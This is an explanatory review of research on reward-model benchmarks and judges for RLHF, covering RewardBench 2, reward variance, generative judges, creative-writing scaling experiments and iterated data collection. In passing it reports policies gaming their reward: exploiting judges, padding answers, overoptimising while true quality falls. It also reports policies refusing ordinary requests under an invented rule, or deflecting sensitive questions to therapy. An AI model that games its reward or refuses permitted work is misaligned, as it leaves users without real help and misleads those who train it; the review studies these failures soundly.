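Experiments of this kind are too expensive to repeat for every new reward model and policy, so developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and labelled answers. The first widely used benchmark was RewardBench (2024), which has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with one better and one worse answer. Some small public reward models score about 90% on it. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder and also tested whether its scores predict how well reward models perform in practice.

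### Building a harder benchmark

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It declines what a written policy says to decline |
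| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question the user asked |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and earns a point if it scores the right one highest. In Ties, it should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

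About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. People wrote some of the answers, and 20 language models generated the rest. The team confirmed that the prompts did not overlap with 20 common tests of language models, because shared questions could create a false link between a reward model's benchmark score and its usefulness.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because of the format, which requires a predictor to rank the right answer above three wrong ones. A predictor that wins each comparison 90% of the time, with independent errors, does this only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time. Real errors overlap, so the loss is usually smaller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on RewardBench 2 in the standard format. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the same questions into pairs, leaving out the Ties subset,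 and reported a score of 90.1% for the same model. The two teams prompted the model differently, but the format seems to account for roughly half of the drop.

Harder questions probably explain much of the rest, and overfitting to the first benchmark may also contribute. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of their own. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely for these models than for other developers' models, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

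The wrong answers in RewardBench 2 are a weakness when the benchmark is used to judge how reward models handle stronger systems. Some of the factual errors came from models that the team had instructed to make subtle mistakes, and reward models caught these more easily than mistakes that models made unprompted. In the safety domain, recent models gave wrong answers so rarely that the team had to use older or deliberately unsafe models and simple jailbreaks. As language models improve, benchmarks of this type depend more on manufactured mistakes, and a high score on those may overstate how well a reward model catches the mistakes a strong model makes unprompted.

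RewardBench 2 labels an answer as factually right or wrong only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agree, so an answer with an error that both models miss can enter the benchmark labeled as right.

### Selecting among 16 answers

Malik and colleagues first compared benchmark scores with results from best-of-16 selection. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest, and the team graded the selected answers. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average grade of the answers it selected was 0.87.

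The correlation is strong partly because the 113 models ranged widely, from very poor to very good. Malik and colleagues list both figures for 17 of their reward models. The correlation calculated from their table is 0.92 across all 17 models and 0.66 without the three worst. The benchmark therefore separates bad reward models from good ones more reliably than it ranks the good ones.

All the candidate answers came from a single model with 8 billion parameters. The team considered three other models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. These were no larger but had more training after pretraining, and too many of their 16 answers were correct. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, a random pick is right 94% of the time, so even a perfect reward model can add only 6 percentage points. With their answers, results on the different tests also stopped correlating, which suggests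 that the results had become mostly noise.

The correlation of 0.87 is therefore evidence only about selecting among a fairly weak model's answers. The failed attempts with better generators don't show that reward models misjudge stronger answers, because the questions were too easy to test this. A fair test would need harder questions that the stronger model still often gets wrong.

### Training a policy

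The team next used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. The policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Most of the reward models started from the same model family as the policy and were trained on prompts similar to the policy's training prompts. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead, and two were trained only on a different set of prompts.

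| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts, decent | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage and prompts, poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine decent reward models from the same lineage, the benchmark score made almost no difference to how much the policy improved. The lowest scorer raised the policy's score by 6.1 points, slightly more than the highest scorer did. The gains may have levelled off more because of the policy's limits than the reward models' limits, since direct preference optimisation on similar data reached 60.3.

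The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet the top scorer improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. The correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's result is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 when three poor models are excluded.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT count as different lineages here, even though both were trained from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. If that difference is enough to make a reward model work poorly, a developer can't assume that a reward model built for an old policy will train its successor well. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from only three reward models from one other starting point and a single policy.

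Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters. The mismatched models were good at choosing among the starting policy's answers, so the problem must come from how training uses their scores or from the answers the policy writes later. The same three models also scored well on the first RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests robustness to changes in style, so those benchmarks did not predict the problem either.

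### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if its scores barely differ, because reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

Suppose a policy gives answer A with probability $p$ and answer B otherwise, and a single parameter $\theta$ controls the choice through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average reward is $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is

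$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B).$$

With $p = 0.5$ and scores of 3 and 2, the slope is 0.25. With scores of 2.51 and 2.49, the order is the same but the slope is 0.005, so each training step is 50 times smaller.

For any number of answers, Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance. If $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the policy, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

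They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 would raise the variance, so reward models have to be compared on a common scale. A reward model has low variance on that scale if most of its score range covers answers the policy never writes. For example, it might score competent prose far above gibberish but give all competent prose similar scores.

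The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy may be nearly useless for another. An old reward model may give similarly high scores to nearly all of a stronger policy's answers, and the policy would then improve slowly even if the ranking was correct. This failure is less dangerous than overoptimisation because quality stalls instead of falling.

The experiments used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and a larger reward model as the gold evaluator. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. These five were between 59% and 66% accurate on the policy's answers, and their scores had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The team made a sixth by compressing the gold evaluator's scores without changing their order, which kept it 100% accurate but lowered the variance to 0.11. The policy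 improved much more slowly when trained with the sixth reward model than with the other five.

Across the six reward models, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold score after one pass through the data was 0.83. The correlation with the gain was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. These negative correlations are due in large part to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

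A reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers can differ considerably from its accuracy on other models' answers. The reward model trained only on other models' answers was 76% accurate on such answers but 59% accurate on the policy's. The one trained only on the policy's answers was 63% accurate on other models' answers and 66% accurate on the policy's. A benchmark built from other models' answers would rank the first reward model higher, even though the second is more accurate on this policy's answers.

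None of this affects best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however close its scores are. This may partly explain why RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 results better than they predict training results, though Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance.

Reward model accuracy still matters in longer training. In the experiments, the gold score levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when policies were trained with an imperfect reward model instead of the gold evaluator. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score with less KL divergence.

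### Errors that do little harm

In a follow-up study, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that overrating a bad answer usually does little harm if its score stays below the average for the policy's answers, because training still makes the bad answer less likely.

Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the correct scores are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others, and that the policy writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Trained on these scores, the policy first learns to give the mediocre answer nearly every time and then stalls, because it hardly ever produces the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, which pairwise accuracy would count as a mistake, the policy learns to give the best answer without first settling on the mediocre one.

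The team used this analysis to adjust the usual accuracy measure for each policy so that it ignores errors unlikely to do harm. They then trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models chosen to span a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than plain accuracy did, but still only weakly, with a correlation below 0.4. Some correlations between accuracy and gain were negative.

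These results help to interpret an earlier finding, the accuracy paradox. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to give relevant, factual and complete answers, and found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones. Separate high-accuracy models graded the results, so errors in those graders could affect the comparison. The finding is a good reason not to select reward models by accuracy alone, but it does little to justify choosing a less accurate one. Razin and colleagues prove that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

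A reward model's size may sometimes predict its usefulness better than its benchmark score does. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the model being trained raised its reward by writing longer answers.

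### Predicting human votes

The studies so far graded policies with automated tests or other reward models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people grade them instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 models. It also includes a separate set of answers that a program can mark as correct or incorrect.

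"How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF" validated its benchmark by using nine leading reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers. A reward model's accuracy at predicting earlier human votes was the best predictor of how well its trained model did, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones predicted less well, which makes sense because the outcome was popularity with voters, not correctness. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome.

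A reward model's scores in its weakest categories were more informative than its average score, and using them raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated of the nine policies, although the bottom four had ratings too close to rank.

With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Direct preference optimisation also trained each policy on a fixed set of answers from the starting model, so the policy could not generate new answers during training that exploited the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may need reward models with different qualities. In the later reinforcement learning test by Malik and colleagues, the three mismatched reward models were among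 the most accurate on these human votes, but policies trained with them performed poorly.

### Checking the reasons for a verdict

Lai and colleagues found a similar problem in generative judges. They compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on HelpSteer3, on RewardBench 2 and on the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations. They then used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose in both cases, but performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

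A judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but say it won because of its bullet points. To count such cases, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3, then check whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. On HelpSteer3, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's.

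A policy can exploit such a judge by adding bullet points without otherwise improving its answers. Training the judge on verdicts alone can make this worse. For Qwen3-14B, it raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons from 40% to 47%. R-Align, which rewards a judge only if both the verdict and the reason are right, raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29%.

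Lai and colleagues then calculated how closely two measures on HelpSteer3 correlated with the trained policies' average results on eight tests. The correlation was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for the share of all pairs for which a judge gave both the right verdict and the right reason. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

The paper doesn't state its sample size, but its description fits only seven judges: RRM-32B, and three versions each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. If so, the 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap, at roughly −0.5 to 0.9 for the lower one and 0.7 to 0.99 for the higher one. Much of the difference between the correlations also depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the paper's tables are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure.

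Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them, so the stricter measure partly reflects how similar a judge is to Gemini. Gemini's checks agreed well with human checks, but the sample had only 53 cases. The result suggests that reasons carry extra information, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much. In the 2026 study of creative writing, the benchmark ranking of some judges reversed in training.

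### What a score is good for

Malik and colleagues describe a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for successful reinforcement learning. In their results, every reward model that scored poorly trained the policy badly, but so did some that scored very well. It therefore makes sense to reject reward models with low scores and to test those with high scores further.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the best-calibrated reward models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be accurate. However, the rankings by calibration and accuracy differed enough that a developer who needs trustworthy probabilities has to check calibration separately.

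Malik and colleagues consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing a finished reward model for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, they advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring model instead of using the model itself. They mean training a new reward model with the same data and settings, starting from a model in the policy's own lineage and using prompts like those the policy will train on.

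A developer with a stronger policy would then build a new reward model from the same model family. RewardBench 2, whose answers come from models of 2024 and earlier, could show whether the training method worked on answers like those. Checking the new reward model on the stronger policy's answers would still require new labels.

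## Larger policies and stronger judges in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested generative judges of short stories with four sizes of policy and five sizes of judge. Stories have no correct answer to check against, so the results depend heavily on the model used in place of human readers.

### From Reddit votes to trained policies

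*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) paired stories that people posted on Reddit in response to the same writing prompt and labeled the one with more upvotes as preferred. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner had to lead by a clear margin. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

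Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold evaluator. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The team trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the evaluator's labels for about 22,000 other pairs of Reddit stories. They then used each judge to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online preference optimisation. The judge compared each pair of stories in both orders, and the trainer discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

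Errors can build up along this chain. One 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 83% of test pairs. If its errors were independent of the gold evaluator's, it would agree with the Reddit votes on only

$$0.79 \times 0.83 + 0.21 \times 0.17 \approx 0.69$$

of pairs, where the second term covers pairs on which the two errors cancel.

The study compared two types of judge. A direct judge writes only its verdict, and it learned by copying the gold evaluator's verdicts. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and it learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded attempts ending in the right verdict. Because the two types differ in both training and format, the study can't separate the effects of each.

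The team saved samples of each policy's stories every 10 steps for about 460 steps. The gold evaluator compared these samples, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated policies

On the fixed test labeled by the gold evaluator, reasoning judges were more accurate than direct judges at every size. Earlier work gave some reason to expect this advantage to carry over to new stories. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) reported that judges trained on their own reasoning matched scalar reward models on familiar data and clearly outperformed them on unfamiliar data.

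Fein and colleagues found that reasoning lowered accuracy on the Reddit votes from 78% to 72%, but their judges had learned to reason from explanations written by GPT-4.1. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on a larger model's reasoning, its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. The way a judge learns to reason may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

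The ranking of direct and reasoning judges usually reversed in training. The table shows the peak rating of the policy trained by the direct judge minus that of the policy trained by the reasoning judge.

| Policy | Judge | Gap in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
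| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight settings, and the interval for the rating gap lies entirely above zero in five of them. The average gap of 126 points corresponds to a win rate of 67%. Policies trained by direct judges also lost fewer points after their peak, an average of 60 compared with 130.

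The result is less certain than the intervals make it look. They come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't cover variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run per judge type. The eight settings also share judges. The same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge appears in four of them, so if it happened to turn out badly, half the table would be affected.

Ratings also fluctuate during training. In a separate comparison, the rating of a policy trained by an off-the-shelf reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 in 10 steps, about as much as the average gap between direct and reasoning judges. A peak rating can be high by chance, but policies trained by direct judges still rated higher in the same seven settings, by 107 points on average, when each run was scored by the average of its best five snapshots.

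A second experiment compared judges that differed only in the amount of training, not in format or training method. The team saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each version. Training with the step-250 version, which was 79.2% accurate, produced a better policy than training with the more accurate final version. This result also rests on single runs.

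Part of the explanation may again be that some errors matter more than others in training. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one, relative to its starting point. If the judge picks the better story, the loss is $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. If it picks the worse one, the loss is $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The gradients differ by

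$$\nabla \ell_- - \nabla \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta,$$

so the effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the policy's parameters affect that particular pair. Two judges with the same number of errors can push a policy in quite different directions.

The fixed test also used stories written by people, while training used stories written by the policy. Raychev and colleagues tried to calculate how often each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on the policy's stories, but they could not reliably identify the stories from the surviving records. It is unclear, then, whether the reasoning judges became less accurate on these stories or stayed as accurate but made errors that did more damage.

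### What a larger policy changed

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies reached their highest gold rating earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of the 460 steps.

The 4-billion-parameter policy clearly overoptimised for its own judge. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating by that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. The gold ratings imply that the step-320 version would win 85% of comparisons with the step-460 version.

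Direct judges of the same size did not show this pattern. Larger policies reached higher gold ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450. Moving from the 4-billion to the 8-billion-parameter policy raised the peak by about 250 points with a direct judge, but by only about 80 with a reasoning judge. But the larger policy probably wrote better stories even before this training, so its higher rating doesn't show that it learned more from the judge.

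The direct judges might also have failed if training had continued. The four highest-rated policies trained by direct judges all peaked between steps 420 and 460, at the end of the recorded data. In another test with a direct judge, the policy got its highest gold rating under the weakest of five constraints. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much optimisation a direct judge can withstand.

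The early peaks may not conflict with the 2022 finding that two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, because Raychev and colleagues measured progress in training steps, and a larger policy could have moved further in each step. The surviving KL records are too heavily processed to check this. Each policy size had only one run, so the result doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a good reason to check a stronger policy's outputs early when reusing a judge.

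### Judges larger than the policy

Making a direct judge larger than the policy still helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak gold rating rose from 1,488 with a direct judge of the same size to 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Larger reasoning judges generally helped too, but the 8-billion-parameter one slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 to 1,451).

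A formula fitted to all 16 runs gives about 136 points per doubling of judge size for direct judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Because it has six coefficients, the formula is more useful for summarizing these runs than for predicting others.

Developers with a fixed total number of parameters may have to divide them between policy and judge differently for direct judges than for reasoning judges. With a direct judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,645 over the policy's best five snapshots, compared with 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With a reasoning judge, the smaller policy and larger judge scored higher, at 1,488 compared with 1,402.

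Larger judges also did better in an experiment that had an answer key and so needed no gold evaluator. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems against eight off-the-shelf judges that answered directly. The judges accepted more of the policies' answers as training went on, but the policies' accuracy on held-out problems barely improved and often fell. The table shows the share of wrong answers that three Qwen judges accepted late in training.

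| Judge | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 99% | 98% |
| 3B | 86% | 78% |
| 7B | 47% | 54% |

Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers from both policies, but some still accepted most of them. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters accepted 76% of wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%.

The larger policy was better than the smaller one at getting wrong answers past the 7-billion-parameter judge but worse at getting them past the 3-billion-parameter judge, so this experiment doesn't confirm that larger policies exploit judges more. Both policies were very small, and only one of the eight judges was smaller than the policy it trained.

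*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash quickly exploited a weaker, frozen Flash Lite judge, and that it exploited even weaker judges faster. The benefit of a stronger judge therefore holds across stories, mathematics and several model families, but the policy-size result has much less support.

### Doubts about the gold evaluator

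The comparison between direct and reasoning judges depends on a gold evaluator that is a direct judge from the Qwen3 family. On unfamiliar stories, the gold evaluator and the smaller direct judges may share preferences that they didn't learn from the Reddit votes. A policy that exploited those preferences would raise its gold rating without writing better stories. Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold evaluator with the original Qwen3-32B on stories from early and late in training, to see whether the effect of fine-tuning fades, but they haven't run this test.

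Another judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the two types' peak outputs and preferred the stories from policies trained by direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). It preferred them in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive, but it casts doubt on the size of the advantage. The gold ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% in the two settings, both above the second judge's 95% intervals. Noise in the second judge's choices would pull its win rates towards 50%, and the gold ratings are uncertain too, so the discrepancy is smaller than it looks. The second judge is another direct judge from the Qwen3 family, so even its agreement would have been weak evidence.

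Repetition in the stories is another reason for caution. When the policy and the direct judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's outputs at its peak began with the same line. A judge that compares one pair at a time can't detect repetition across prompts. Human raters who saw one pair each might also miss it, but someone who read 20 of the stories would notice.

No one had people rate the trained policies' stories. The closest human check comes from Fein and colleagues, who had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. A scalar reward model trained on the Reddit votes picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41%.

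This reward model had agreed with 78% of the votes on human-written stories, and the best and worst of 64 should be easier to tell apart than a typical pair. The model is therefore much less accurate at predicting which machine-written stories crowdworkers prefer, even before any policy is optimised against it. But this may only be because crowdworkers and Reddit users have different tastes.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) found the opposite ranking with a reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the gold evaluator. This model labeled the training data for smaller Qwen3 judges and rated the policies trained with those judges. Its ratings eventually fell for policies trained with direct judges but reached very high levels for those trained with reasoning judges. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold evaluator's written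 reasoning, so in both studies the higher-ranked judges were the ones most like the gold evaluator.

The high ratings did not reflect good answers. In the outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected, one policy refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them and praised its own refusal. This policy still beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

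Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which is closer to Raychev and colleagues' method. On a fixed test of agreement with the gold evaluator, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 85.1, while one that had first learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning scored 85.9. Despite the similar scores, policies trained with the reinforcement-only judges got worse by the gold evaluator's ratings, while policies trained with the other judges kept improving.

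Both studies suggest that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't determine how highly a gold evaluator will rate policies trained with that judge. They don't show whether direct or reasoning judges lead to better writing, because which type did better depended on the gold evaluator, and no people compared the results.

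## Retraining the predictor on newer models' outputs

The main practical response to these problems is to collect human comparisons of the latest policy's answers and retrain the predictor on them. Anthropic and Meta both did this in early large projects. This method requires new human labels in every round, and as the answers improve, each label gives less information about which answer is better.

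### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues first tested how long a fixed predictor stays accurate during policy training. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate predictor on each half. They then trained policies against the first predictor and scored them with the second as well. The two predictors' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first predictor gave higher scores on average, which suggests that the policies had started to exploit errors specific to it. Larger predictors were more robust than smaller ones.

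This test needs no new human labels, but as Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out, it can miss errors that the two predictors share.

The team attributed the divergence, and its predictors' lower accuracy on pairs of high-scoring answers, to a shortage of very good answers in the data. It responded with what it called iterated online training. Crowdworkers compared answers from the best current policy. The team added these comparisons to the existing ones, then trained a new predictor and then a new policy from scratch. It repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so the team deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the new data diverse.

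An earlier failure shows why the new comparisons have to include good answers. To collect harmlessness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful of each pair. The conversations became more harmful as a result, and the data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Many policies then learned to answer any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. Their harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the comparison data, so the predictor had little basis for preferring better replies. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped. The team planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead.

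For helpfulness, the new data clearly improved the policy. In a controlled experiment, the team trained one predictor on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers and another on about 15,000 comparisons each from the original model, best-of-n selection and the online policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second predictor. The two datasets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the online policies' answers, because best-of-n answers made up another third of the mixture. The team also suspected that its crowdworkers got better during the project, which could have improved the later labels.

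### Meta's Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models, describes the same practice on a larger scale. Before each round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions of the chat model. The report warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't exposed to the new answers. Meta collected over 1 million comparisons in total, and its reward models improved as the data accumulated.

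In a project like this, adding newer comparisons also makes the dataset larger, so the improvement doesn't show how much a developer would gain from replacing old comparisons with new ones, or from collecting more of the old kind.

A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data suggests that adding more comparisons of older models' outputs improves accuracy slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised held-out accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and making the predictor ten times larger raised it by about 1.6 points.

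### Fresh data and more data

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) separated the two effects in a simulation. A gold evaluator with 7 billion parameters labelled answers from a policy with 410 million, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each of four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, using answers from the previous round's policy. The study compared three training sets: only the newest comparisons, all comparisons so far, and a sample from all rounds that kept the total constant.

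All three prevented the collapse seen after a single round, when the gold score fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200 nats. Using only the newest comparisons kept the amount of data the same as in the first round, so fresh data helped even when the total didn't grow. Keeping all the comparisons worked best by a wide margin, followed by sampling from all rounds, which did slightly better than using only the newest. Old comparisons therefore remained useful after the policy had changed.

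The advantage of keeping all the comparisons may be unusually large in Wolf and colleagues' study, which started with 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than 2,000. A developer who already has a million comparisons would probably gain less from keeping them all.

Retraining the predictor also doesn't repair a policy that has already exploited the old one. Restarting from the original policy in every round, as Anthropic did, was the most reliable method. When the team continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier policies worked better than this, but it could not fix runs that had overoptimised badly.

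Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after four. The most successful method restarted from the same small policy each time, so the experiment tests repeated optimisation and provides little evidence about more capable models. The gold evaluator also labelled every round without noise, whereas human labels usually get noisier as answers get closer in quality.

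### Why each label is worth less

If a better policy's answers differ less in quality, people choose the better answer less reliably. If a developer wants the majority of independent raters voting on the same pair to favour the better answer 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the number of raters needed grows quickly as the difference in quality shrinks.

| Gap in true score | Share of people who choose the better answer | Votes needed |
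|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 43 |
| 0.25 | 56% | about 170 |

When two answers are close in quality, halving the gap between them quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which is better. Votes on close answers are still informative, and with $n$ votes the standard error of the estimated gap is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, slightly smaller than for a large gap. But a smaller gap requires a more precise estimate. A developer doesn't need to identify the better answer in every pair, because a predictor can learn the same pattern from many pairs. The total number of comparisons needed to learn that pattern still grows in much the same way.

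Noisy labels also limit the accuracy that any predictor can reach. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first answer in a pair. Two raters chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and a perfect predictor matches a single vote with probability $\tfrac12(1 + |2p-1|)$. If raters agree on a share $a$ of all pairs, then the average of $(2p-1)^2$ is $2a-1$. The average of $|2p-1|$ can't exceed the square root of that, so

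$$\mathrm{acc} \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

With 62% agreement, no predictor can match more than about 74% of single votes. With 56% agreement, the limit is about 67%.

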